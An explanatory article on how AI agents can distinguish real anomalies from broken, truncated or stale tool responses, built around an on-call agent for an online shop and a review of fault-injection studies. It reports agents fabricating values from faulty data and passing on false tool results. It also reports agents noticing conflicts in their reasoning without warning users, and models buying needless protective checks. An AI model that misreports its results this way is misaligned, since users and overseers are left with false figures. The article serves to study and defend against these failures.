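# How an AI agent can tell a real anomaly from a broken or stale tool response

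## What a surprising tool response can mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, using the result of each to choose the next. The model itself only reads and writes text, so it depends on tools for everything else, such as searching the web, querying a database, running code or restarting a server. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Software outside the model runs the call and adds the result, called the tool response, to the text the model reads next. The response can be data, an error message, confirmation that an action took place, or nothing.

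Most tool responses are correct and unremarkable. A surprising one is harder to interpret because the same output can come from an unusual state of the world, a broken or outdated tool, or a badly chosen question. A person who doubts a thermometer can step outside, but an agent that doubts a tool can usually only call another tool, whose response is open to the same doubts.

How much this limits an agent depends on what its tools can record. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) tests systems that look for the causes of software failures. One of them, RCLAgent, relied mainly on traces, which record a request as it passes between services. In many of the test incidents, the fault was in an underlying machine. Those machines produce no traces, so RCLAgent could not observe the fault directly. Delay also limits an agent. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study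 of its own product, points out that an operations agent reconstructs what happened from logs and metrics after the fact. If the system has changed in the meantime, the agent is reasoning from old evidence.

### The running example

An AI agent might work as the on-call engineer for an online shop, responding to alarms from the running service, including at night. The shop keeps its orders in a database with 12 replicas, which are copies on separate servers that share the load and can replace one another. At 3:10 a.m., the agent queries its metrics tool, which returns "0 of 12 replicas healthy". The agent has permission to restart replicas and to move the whole shop to a backup site.

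The shop is invented, but agents with similar powers already run in test environments. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) is a benchmark that tests on-call agents with a continuous stream of faults in working software. In one run, an agent grouped the relevant alerts, found the service with the bad release and rolled it back three minutes after the fault began, while four other faults were active. An agent working this fast has little time to question whether its tool responses are correct.

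There are three explanations for "0 of 12".

In a **real anomaly**, the metrics tool's report is correct and all 12 replicas are down, perhaps because someone sent them all the same bad configuration.

A surprising response can come from a **tool fault**, where the replicas are fine but the response is wrong. For example, the program that collects their health readings might have crashed, and code later in the pipeline might have turned the missing data into a zero.

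**The agent may have made a mistake.** In this case, the tool works as designed and its figure is accurate, but the agent misunderstands what the figure describes. The agent may have put the wrong cluster name into its query, or queried the test environment, which the team shuts down at night. Its expectation may also be out of date because the team moved the database to new servers last week and switched off the 12 old replicas on purpose.

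*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) records a real instance of a wrong query. An agent asked to find clinical trials with violations of FDAAA 801, a US rule on trial reporting, searched the registry ClinicalTrials.gov for "FDAAA 801 Violations". The response was empty because the term that works there is "FDAAA 801" alone, but it could be mistaken for evidence that no trials had violated the rule.

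A surprising response can reflect both a real anomaly and a faulty tool reading. For example, a network failure that takes down half of the replicas may also cut the metrics tool off from the other half, so that the outage is real but the tool's figure is wrong.

### Kinds of tool fault

For an agent, the most important difference between tool faults is whether they produce an error message. Kraishan (2026) sorted faults this way in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* before testing how agents handle them. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters all produce an error that the agent can see. When Kraishan's tests corrupted a value, the call still succeeded but returned, for instance, a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing one element. Agents treated faults with an error message as a problem much more often than faults without one.

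| Kind | What it is | Instance in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Loud fault | A failure that comes with an error, such as a timeout or a refused permission | The metrics query times out |
| Quiet fault | A normal, well-formed response with wrong content | The tool returns 0 healthy replicas when 12 are running |
| Stale reading | A response that was correct once but is too old for the decision at hand | The figure comes from a stored copy, made during a planned restart that ended 40 minutes ago |
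| Partial response | A response with only part of the data and no sign that the rest is missing | The agent asks for the last hour's alerts and gets the first 100 of 340 |
| False success | A confirmation of an action whose intended change did not happen | The agent restarts a replica, receives "restarted", and the replica stays down |

The last three also usually come without an error message. They are named separately because a check that catches one may miss another. For example, a timestamp shows that a reading is old, but not that a list is truncated.

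### Where a response goes wrong on its way to the agent

Several pieces of software lie between the replicas and the agent's statement about them, and each can lose information. In a September 2026 audit, Singh and colleagues examined each step in such a chain. Their test bed was ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software.

Their chain has four links. The first is the resource itself, typically a biological database with a public website. The second is its API, which other programs use to query it. The third is ToolUniverse's wrapper, code that turns the agent's call into an API request and passes on selected fields of the answer. The fourth is the agent, which reads those fields and writes its conclusion. The auditors looked for what they call silent failures, in which the call appears to succeed but returns information that is incomplete, altered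 or ambiguous for the task, without adequate warning to the agent or the user.

The auditors drew 63 resources at random. For each one, a coding agent read the documentation, release notes and reported bugs, then listed suspected failures, mostly places where the website, API and wrapper disagreed. The auditors turned each suspicion into concrete queries, and a second agent ran them through ToolUniverse. The queries asked for scientific information without telling the agent to look for a failure, so that the auditors could see what it would do unprompted. If a suspected failure appeared in the first run, the agent ran four more queries; otherwise, it ran two more. The coding agent judged the outcomes. Two of the authors then rechecked 15 of the resources by hand, covering 198 test cases. The published counts include only these cases.

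Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper, and could not place three. That leaves 11 that arose in either the resource itself or the agent's reading of a usable response. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences, followed by problems with search, filtering and ranking, with 20. In seven of the 15 resources, more than half of the test cases failed.

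Individual cases show what a lost field or a hidden limit does to a conclusion:

- A search of EMDB, a structural biology archive with over 61,000 entries, returns at most 1,000 rows. An agent that describes these as "the records" has turned a cap into a claim of completeness. The auditors call this silent amplification.
- The API of BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, supplies measures of each genome's completeness and contamination. The wrapper drops them, and the agent has no way to tell a good genome from a poor one.
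- ChIP-Atlas, a database on gene regulation, returned a score of 500, and the agent read it as a raw count. The documentation defines the score as −10·log₁₀(q), where q measures statistical significance, so 500 stands for a q of 10⁻⁵⁰. Every link before the agent had worked.

The audit began from suspected failures that a language model had found in documentation, and Singh and colleagues warn that its proportions do not represent agent–tool interaction in general. They also describe their choice of the 15 resources inconsistently, as random in one passage and as based on documented candidate failures in another. Some of the 91 are functions that a website offers but its API lacks, a gap that limits an agent but does not necessarily give it a false reading. The audit is good evidence that a response can lose meaning at every link and that much of the loss happens before the agent reads anything,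 but it cannot be used to estimate how likely a particular response is to be wrong.

For the on-call agent, the links are the replicas, the monitoring system that collects their readings, the wrapper around that system's query interface, and the agent itself. If the wrapper writes 0 when the monitoring system has no data, it can return "0 of 12" even though every replica is running.

### Acting on a false reading, dismissing a true one

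If the agent mistakes a false reading for an outage, it restarts 12 working replicas or moves the shop to the backup site, which may cause a real outage. If it mistakes a true reading for a tool fault, customers still can't place orders while it waits. Treating a correct response as faulty is a false alarm about the tool.

In October 2025, an automated system with no language model made a disruption at Amazon's cloud service AWS worse by acting on false readings. The system ran health checks on the nodes that distribute traffic and removed any that failed. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that some checks failed even though the nodes and the servers behind them worked. Results alternated between good and bad, so the system repeatedly took working capacity out of service and restored it. This also put more load on the health checks and delayed them further. According to AWS's *Summary of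 the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), load balancer connection errors were elevated from 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. on October 20.

Making an agent more suspicious of all surprising responses reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose the agent cannot tell true surprising readings from false ones and acts on 70 percent of both. It then acts on 70 percent of the false readings and dismisses 30 percent of the true ones. If it becomes warier and acts on only 40 percent, it dismisses 60 percent of the true ones. The two error rates add up to 100 percent at every setting, so the agent can reduce both only if it has evidence that differs between true and false readings. It can use probability to work out how much weight to give that evidence.

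Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) observed this tradeoff in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave agents correct and deliberately falsified tool responses under different instructions, and averaged the results over six models. Telling agents to compare responses with prior knowledge and the limits of the task lowered the share of falsified search results that reached final answers from 75.4 to 67.6 percent, but it also lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the share less, to 70.0 percent, but left accuracy at 94.2 percent.

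When models did arithmetic with a code runner, the instruction to compare lowered their adoption of wrong results from 40.2 to 31.2 percent, and their accuracy with correct results stayed at about 100 percent. This is probably because the models can do most of these sums unaided, so they have a reliable answer to compare with the response. On a search question about recent events, they often have only old information, and telling them to consult it makes them doubt true and false results alike.

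### Trust calibration

Research on automation dealt with the same two errors well before language models. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See adopt the terms "misuse" for relying on automation when it doesn't merit it and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped.

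"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" defines calibration as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution, a separate property, is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability makes only a small difference in trust.

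An agent may have two tools, one right in 98 of 100 responses and the other in 62. If it relies on both as though they were right 80 times in 100, its trust matches their average reliability, but it trusts the first too little and the second too much. Raising or lowering its trust in both by the same amount can't fix this. Lee and See therefore also ask for specificity, meaning trust that applies to a particular function and follows changes over time. An agent may be right to rely fully on a metrics tool on an ordinary night and very little while the monitoring system is being upgraded. The kind of tool also matters. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and similar tools, which draw on noisy sources, systematically make agents overconfident.

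Most of this applies to agents, because comparing reliance with reliability does not require a human. For an agent, trust calibration is how well its reliance on a tool matches the tool's reliability. The psychology applies less easily. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, partly a matter of feeling, that comes between a person's beliefs and the decision to rely. Researchers can measure what a language model does with a response without assuming it has such an attitude. Kraishan notes that agents' acceptance of quiet faults closely resembles human over-reliance, but leaves open whether the mechanism is the same.

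Lee and See list three kinds of information that support well-founded trust, and these apply better to an AI agent: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An on-call agent can use all three if its builder supplies them. For a metrics tool, they could be its record of errors, the fact that it stores figures for five minutes, and a note that it does not cover the test environment.

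An agent that has the information may still use it badly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven language models on 324 scenarios. In each one, a model had to decide three times in a row whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. The partners were collaborators and advisers, not tools, but deciding whether to trust a tool response has the same form. The scenarios fixed every cost and probability, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

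In one scenario, the cheapest approach was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to add protection after a failure, but they paid for more than they needed in both cases. Six of the seven models also bought checks that were not worth the price, and 61 of the 108 needless checks could not have reduced later costs even if they had been free. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better, making the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios. However, its prompt included the partner's rules and all the costs, while an agent looking at a result like "0 of 12" has to estimate both.

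## How often current agents notice a bad response

Researchers measure how agents handle bad responses by fault injection, in which they corrupt or block a tool's response and record what the agent does next. Because they planted the fault, they know which responses were bad. According to Kraishan, Sun and colleagues used this method in 2024 to give language models a faulty calculator, and found that the models often accepted wrong results that came without an error message. Most of the 2026 experiments put the fault in the middle of a longer task, where the agent has a plan to carry out and nobody asks it to judge the response.

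Some of these experiments measure whether the agent mentions the problem, some whether the false content reaches its final answer, and some whether the agent completes the task. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### With and without an error message

Kraishan measured most directly how often agents notice a bad response. The experiment used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated software such as a file system or a travel booking service. Six models ran each task without a fault and with each of the four faults described earlier, three loud ones and a corrupted value. The fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. The analysis covered 1,694 of the 1,920 trials. In the rest, the fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool. A separate language model then read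 the tool call, the response and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the response as a problem. It was not told whether there had been a fault.

Agents noticed the bad response in 91.3 percent of trials with a loud fault, such as a timeout or a missing tool, and in 58.8 percent of trials with a quiet one, such as a corrupted value. The rates for the three loud faults were within half a percentage point of each other, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Timeouts and corrupted values typically occurred at the same step of the task, so timing does not explain why agents noticed them at different rates.

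Agents reported a problem in 58.8 percent of the corrupted trials, but they also did so in 26.8 percent of the fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded. Some of their reports in the corrupted trials therefore probably had nothing to do with the corruption. The 32-point difference is a better measure of how much the wrong content changed what agents wrote. To notice a corrupted value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows. It might see that a fuel level is higher than the tank can hold, or that a list has lost an item since the last call.

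*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent honestly reports that it has no answer. The researchers wrote 1,024 requests for values held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a stock count. The tool returned an unusable response to each request and repeated it on every retry. The main results cover one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the 688 requests that the tool should have been able to answer. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's response could not support, or if it gave a false reason for not providing one, such as a lack of access to balances.

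With a prompt like those that companies use, 14.1 percent of answers were dishonest. When the response carried an error status, none were. When the status was "ok", the rate depended on what the response contained:

| Content of a response marked "ok" | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| The value replaced by a redaction notice | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% |
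| The wrong structure, without the needed field | 14.0% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The average over these six rows is 18.8 percent. The highest rate needs some caution because Sethi and colleagues also counted an agent as fabricating if it passed on the redaction notice or the garbled text as the value. Such an answer is wrong, but the user can see at once that something is missing, which they can't with an invented balance.

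Stronger models show the same gap. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 tasks in ToolMaze, a benchmark built from 270 simulated tools. Each task had one version without faults and four with them. The fault was either loud or quiet (a negative stock count, for example), and it affected either one call or every call to the tool. Recovery meant retrying after a temporary fault, finding another route around a permanent one, or stopping when no other route existed.

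Agents whose prompts warned that tools might fail recovered from 81.4 percent of loud temporary faults but only about 28 percent of quiet ones. Their recovery rates for permanent faults were 38.1 percent for loud ones and about 18 percent for quiet ones. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of tasks without faults and less than 6 percent of those with a quiet temporary fault, although calling the same tool again would have returned correct data.

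The three experiments used different tasks and scoring, and all found a large gap, so the finding does not depend on one benchmark's design. The on-call agent will very probably recognise a problem if its metrics query times out, but if the wrapper turns missing data into "0 of 12", the agent's only clue is the number itself.

### Silent ingestion

How an agent acts on a bad response matters more than whether it remarks on it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, followed agents from the fault to their final answers. Their tests used real files with real access permissions, a real database and a small web server. Each of the 30 multi-step tasks had a second route to the answer in case the first failed. Four agents, running on DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, completed 2,100 runs, each with one of nine kinds of fault. A grading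 model compared each final answer with the known correct one and sorted the runs into correct answers, honest failures and fabrications.

"Fabrication" here means any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, even if the agent didn't invent it. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

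The share of runs that ended in fabrication ranged from 6 percent for DeepSeek-V4 to 26 percent for the smaller Llama. Task success was a poor predictor of fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent) but fabricated more than three times as often.

Fabrication rates also varied with the kind of fault. Agents fabricated in 38.3 percent of runs with partial responses, but in only 6.1 percent of runs with a locked database. When the system refused permission, they fabricated in 15.3 percent of runs and admitted failure in 78.1 percent. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2 percent of its runs with partial responses. The fabrication rate for data that was really incomplete may be higher still, because the partial-response fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for instance when the response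 had only one row to begin with.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether agents fabricate because they run short of steps after repeated retries. They counted how often agents retried a call that kept visibly failing, for faults that no retry could clear.

| Retries of the failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
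| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Agents that kept retrying fabricated least, so desperation is not the main cause of fabrication. But this does not show that retrying prevents fabrication, because runs with partial responses raise the rate in the first row. A partial response does not visibly fail, so these runs are counted in that row whatever the agent does. When the system denied permission or required a login, the fabrication rate stayed between 11 and 15 percent however often agents retried.

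Kaynar and colleagues propose a different mechanism, silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them and builds its answer on them without retrying or flagging a problem. They point to 609 runs in which the tool returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of these, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8 percent of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The lack of repeats suggests that the agent accepted the data, but an agent that distrusts a response may go to another source instead of repeating the call. Repeating the call would also have helped little in these runs, since the tool would have returned equally bad data.

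A second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. They tested each version on 27 tasks with all four models, running each combination three times. Agents fabricated information in 35.2 percent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8 percent when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0 percent when it returned a plain statement that the data were unavailable.

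The share of correct answers rose from 42.0 percent with partial data to 60.5 percent with the refusal, while honest failures hardly changed. Agents apparently tried the second route after a refusal but stopped looking when they had partial data. For DeepSeek-V4, fabrication fell from 25 percent with partial data to zero with the refusal, but for the smaller Llama it fell only from 37 to 33 percent.

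This may also explain an apparent conflict with Sethi and colleagues, who found truncation to be the least harmful of their quiet faults. Their responses broke off before the requested value, so the agent had nothing to report, whereas the truncated sales table still had enough rows to add up. Missing data are most dangerous when the remaining data still yield an answer. For example, an on-call agent that receives only the first 100 of 340 alerts can count them and report 100 instead of 340.

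### False content in final answers

In most of that test bed's tasks, the agent could work around the bad data. Yang and colleagues studied false content that was complete, well written and often hard to work around. Their main experiment covered 14 models and three tools, and came before the tests of instructions described earlier.

For web search, the researchers took 418 factual questions and had a language model rewrite the search results to support a false answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model that does part of the agent's work, which returned summaries of papers and novels, each with one false main claim. The third tool ran code for arithmetic, and the researchers multiplied its output by a fixed factor.

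Their main measure is the adoption rate, the share of corrupted responses whose false content ends up in the agent's final answer. An agent uses a search tool because it may not know the answer, so a high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault in the agent. The researchers therefore also report the override rate, the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool.

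| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Lowest and highest model | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 41.1%, 83.4% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 22.5%, 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Code runner | 85.3% | 35.5% | 4.9%, 60.4% | 33.5% |

The four GPT models in the experiment solved between 85 and 94 percent of the arithmetic problems unaided. When the code runner returned a wrong result for a problem they could solve, they still gave that result as their answer 49 to 60 percent of the time.

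For web search, the override rate somewhat overstates the failure. The researchers removed the correct answer from everything the agent could find, so searching again would only have turned up more support for the false answer. An agent is also often right to prefer several current web pages to its own memory. That second reason does not apply to facts that never change, yet the override rate on those questions was 53.9 percent, close to the 56.1 percent on fast-changing ones. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading the altered results, several named Albert II instead.

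Agents do check content to some extent. When search results gave an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6 percent. With the code runner, agents adopted 56.3 percent of moderately wrong results that kept the correct sign, but only 14.7 percent of those with the sign reversed. They adopted 13.0 percent of wrong results on addition, compared with 57.1 percent on logarithms. A false "0 of 12" has the right type and lies within the possible range, so it would pass this sort of check, though an agent might still question it because it is so extreme.

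Six models adopted 40.2 percent of the code runner's false results, but only 1.8 percent when the user's message supplied them. The two conditions also differed in other ways. With the tool, the prompt told the model to use it, and the model ran code before it answered. Yang and colleagues note that tool access and the course of the exchange varied along with how the result was presented. The comparison therefore shows that models can reject these numbers, but not whether they accept them from a tool because they trust it more than a person. For search and the sub-agent, it made little difference whether the result came from the tool or the user's message.

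Errors also build up when a task needs more than one tool. In another test, six models had to find a fact, look up a related value and then do a calculation. More than 98 percent of their answers were right when the tools returned correct content, but accuracy fell to between 20 and 26 percent when both tools returned false content.

### Noticing a problem without reporting it

An agent that gives a false answer may still have noticed that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote before answers in which they adopted false content. Full reasoning was available for two Qwen3 models. When they adopted false content in the arithmetic runs, the smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9 percent of cases and the larger model's in 96.0 percent. The reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0 and 64.2 percent of cases, respectively. An agent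 could work out the right product, note that the tool's figure was different, and then report the tool's figure.

The models almost never told the user when they noticed a bad response. The smaller model warned in none of its 355 false arithmetic answers, and the larger one warned in 12 of 173. In search, both models mentioned a conflict in about half or more of their false answers, but only one of about 1,400 answers included a warning.

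These percentages are an inexact measure of suspicion. The label "conflict" also covers remarks about rounding, formatting and failed code, so some of the flagged reasoning may not concern the false value. The GPT and Gemini models mostly mentioned conflicts less often, but this doesn't show that they notice less, because their makers release only summaries of the reasoning, and for many answers no summary was available.

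Across all 14 models, 4.2 percent of the false answers from search and the code runner came with a warning. Muse Glimmer gave most of those warnings, and without it the share was 1.5 percent. Sethi and colleagues found that warnings were also rare when the data was unusable. Only one of 5,111 responses gave a value and added that it might be unreliable.

Even when agents get the answer right, they often don't mention that a tool response was wrong. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* tested this with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The researchers took runs in which the agent had succeeded, replaced one tool response that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. Over 3,175 such runs with three models, 87.5 percent still ended in the correct answer, but 54.8 percent did so without the agent acknowledging that the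 earlier evidence had been wrong. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but they usually didn't notice false evidence written in fluent prose.

The recovery rate looks far better than the results for altered search, probably largely because of the experiment's design. These agents could find the truth with their next call, whereas the agents in the altered searches could not. The experiment also excluded every question the agent had initially failed. Recovery still varied considerably by model, with GPT-4.1 recovering in 94 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71 to 78 percent.

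If an agent recovers from a bad tool response without reporting it, the tool stays broken for the next agent that calls it. At the online shop, the on-call agent might get a wrong replica count, receive a correct one a minute later and carry on. Unless it reports the wrong count, nobody will repair the metrics tool. A morning report that mentions no problems also doesn't show that the agent had no doubts during the night.

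Kraishan found only weak evidence that agents handle a bad response better when they notice it. Agents recovered in 55.6 percent of the trials in which they treated the response as a problem and 55.7 percent of those in which they did not. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed the problem recovered more often, but this advantage shrank and was no longer statistically reliable once the analysis also accounted for differences between models.

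This is partly because of how recovery is measured. The measure compares the simulated software's state at the end of the trial with its state after a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3 percent of the time, and runs with a corrupted value matched only slightly less often, at 60.4 percent. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and reports it to the user, the software's state doesn't change, so the agent can count as recovered even though the user has a false figure.

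### Whether deliberation helps

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they act or answer. In the experiments, this does not appear to help an agent catch a bad response.

Kraishan compared three reasoning models with models from the same families that answer directly. The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Both groups recovered at about the same rate. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen3, where the direct model noticed faults 84.0 percent of the time and the reasoning model 67.5 percent.

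Kaynar and colleagues found the opposite. When their four agents issued actions directly, without written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent overall and from 38 to 52 percent with partial responses. Yang and colleagues' results also favour reasoning. In both sizes of Qwen3 they tested, the reasoning version adopted fewer plausible false responses from all three tools. In search, for example, the larger model's adoption rate was 57.7 percent with reasoning and 75.7 percent without.

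Two of the experiments include Qwen3 models and reach opposite conclusions about them, so the model family cannot be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that the experiments counted different things. Kraishan relied on what the agent wrote after the response, so an agent that noticed a problem but did not mention it counted as not noticing. The reasoning traces show that Qwen3 models notice problems without mentioning them when they adopt a false result. The comparison also pooled all four kinds of fault, three of which were loud. A reasoning model that read a timeout error and tried something else without comment would score low on noticing and high on changing its action, which is the pattern in the data.

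The other two experiments measured final answers, where silence does not matter. Their results fit Kraishan's better than they first appear to. When the agents lost their written reasoning, the share of correct answers stayed almost the same, at 45.5 percent against 45.6. The additional fabrications replaced honest failures, which fell from 37.1 to about 29 percent. Written reasoning had made these agents more willing to admit that they didn't have the right answer, but had not helped them find it more often. Kraishan's measure of recovery could not detect that change because it was based only on the state of the software.

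How often an agent notices a bad response also depends on the task. In arithmetic, a model that reasons can check a tool's answer by redoing the calculation. The larger Qwen3 model solved 91.1 percent of the problems on its own with reasoning, but only 68.8 percent without it. An agent can't work out how many replicas are running by reasoning alone, so reasoning can only help it notice that the reported number is odd or conflicts with other evidence.

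This evidence is not conclusive. Kraishan's reasoning models had a budget of 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words, and one of them sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Reasoning also did not help Qwen3 in every case. When the code runner's output contained very large errors, the smaller model adopted slightly more false results with reasoning than without it, though the difference could be due to chance. On balance, the evidence suggests that reasoning makes an agent less likely to pass on false content. It does not make the agent reliable, since the Qwen3 models still adopted more than half of the plausible false search results when they reasoned.

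### What is unknown about the strongest models

Most of these results come from small or older models. The evidence for silent ingestion comes from four agents. Two are Llama 3.1 models, and the newest Claude model among them is Haiku 4.5. Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 only to grade the answers. Sethi and colleagues ran their full set of conditions only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran a shorter check on three other small or medium-sized models.

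The best evidence on stronger models is a limited test by Yang and colleagues, who gave 90 of their search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted between 48.9 and 59.3 percent of the false answers and had override rates of 33.3 to 40.0 percent. These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 models in the main test, but the models were still far from resistant. The estimates are rough. Each model ran each question only once with the false results, and Claude Sonnet 5's override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 55 percent.

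It is hard to tell whether the problem will shrink as models improve. Zhu and colleagues fitted trends to six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With each tenfold increase in size, success on undisturbed tasks rose by 17.9 points and recovery from faults rose by 4.9. This suggests that handling faults is partly a separate skill, but six models from different developers cannot establish a trend, and size is only one of the things that make a model stronger. In the 14-model experiment, larger models usually adopted less false content than smaller ones of the same family, but with the code runner, the larger of two open GPT models adopted slightly more.

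Another limitation is that ToolMaze and Kraishan's tasks simulate both the tools and the data. An agent in these simulations cannot check a status page, read last week's incident notes or ask a colleague, any of which might reveal the fault. But real systems produce long, untidy output in which a wrong value is easier to overlook. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

Faults were also far more common in these tests than with most working tools. An agent that meets a fault in nearly every task has more reason to be wary, if it can tell, than one whose metrics tool has worked ten thousand times in a row. The false values were also mostly chosen to be believable, whereas the on-call agent's 3:10 a.m. reading of "0 of 12" is alarming whether it is true or false. An agent may well notice that such a reading is unusual, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether it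 would then draw the right conclusion, because they hardly ever gave agents a reading that was both startling and correct.

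## Checking a response against rules, and confirming that an action took effect

Agents often miss a wrong value that arrives without an error message, but some wrong values break a rule that ordinary code can check. For example, a stock count can't be negative, and a response to a query about one flight shouldn't describe another. A program can test every response against such rules before the model reads it. These checks add almost no overhead, and the program applies them consistently, even over thousands of calls.

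### Six checks, in order

The later checks depend on the earlier ones, since code can't add up a column that is missing.

| Check | What the code looks for | A response that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Error status | An error code, or an error message inside a response marked as successful | Status "ok", with "connection refused" where the count should be |
| Fields and types | Every expected field, holding the right type of value | The number of healthy replicas is missing, or is the word "none" |
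| Completeness | Fewer rows than a separate count gives, a marker for a further page, text that breaks off | 100 alerts and a marker for page 2 |
| Echo of the request | Names, identifiers and dates that match the question | A question about the live database, an answer about the test database |
| Possible values | Numbers within their limits, categories from a known list | 13 of 12 replicas healthy |
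| Relations between fields | Parts that add up to their total, start times before end times | 0 healthy and 0 unhealthy replicas, out of 12 |

Tools don't always set the error status correctly. In a bug report, *Obsidian CLI*, a user of the note-taking program Obsidian describes a defect found while running AI agents in an automated workflow. If the command that moves a note is given a folder that does not exist, it prints an error message but returns exit code 0, the usual signal for success. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports the same problem in recorded traffic from public tools, where a flight-data service put an "invalid ident" error inside a response marked as successful. Code should therefore search the content for error messages as well as read the status.

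If the on-call agent types the wrong cluster name, the response will still match the call, so the echo check should compare the response with the cluster named in the original alarm. The name in the response also has to come from the data, because a name that a wrapper copies from the agent's call will always match the call.

In the running example, the last check is the most useful. When all 12 replicas are down, a working metrics tool should report 0 healthy and 12 unhealthy, for a total of 12. If the collector has crashed and the wrapper has turned missing data into zeros, the tool reports 0 healthy and 0 unhealthy, leaving 12 replicas unaccounted for. The agent can make this comparison only if the wrapper passes on both numbers. A response can still pass all six checks and be false, for instance if the monitoring system counts every replica it can't reach as unhealthy.

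### A truncated order table

At 3:12 a.m., the on-call agent checks whether customers can still place orders by querying the database tool for all orders placed between 2:00 and 3:10, sorted by time. The tool returns 200 rows, the last from 2:41. The agent could easily conclude that orders stopped at 2:41, which would fit an outage of all 12 replicas.

The status is "ok", and every row passes the checks on its content. Each row has an order number, a time, a list of items and a total, all of the right type. The times fall within the period the agent asked about, the totals are positive, and the item prices add up to them. Since the rows contain no errors, inspecting them can't reveal the fault.

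The completeness check then counts the orders in the database that meet the same conditions, and there are 338. The tool has a limit of 200 rows and dropped the other 138 without a message. Once the agent fetches them, it sees that the last order is from 3:09. Orders were still arriving a minute before the alarm, although the truncated table had suggested an outage that began half an hour ago.

The count must use the same conditions as the original query. Ideally, the period has already ended, because new orders would otherwise change the number between the two queries. If a tool can't count, the code can request the row after the last one it received. A result is especially suspect when its number of rows exactly equals a known limit.

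### Rules learned from clean runs

Writing such rules by hand for hundreds of tools takes a lot of work, so Panthi and Abdelfattah's Outcome Monitors learn them from records of runs in which nothing went wrong. The main tests used ToolMaze, the benchmark of simulated tools in which agents rarely recovered from quiet faults.

The learning program used 400 fault-free workflows, split into five groups. For each group, it learned rules only from the other four, so that it never tested a rule on a workflow it had learned from. It looked for these regularities in each tool's responses:

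- Fields that appear in every response, and the types of value they hold.
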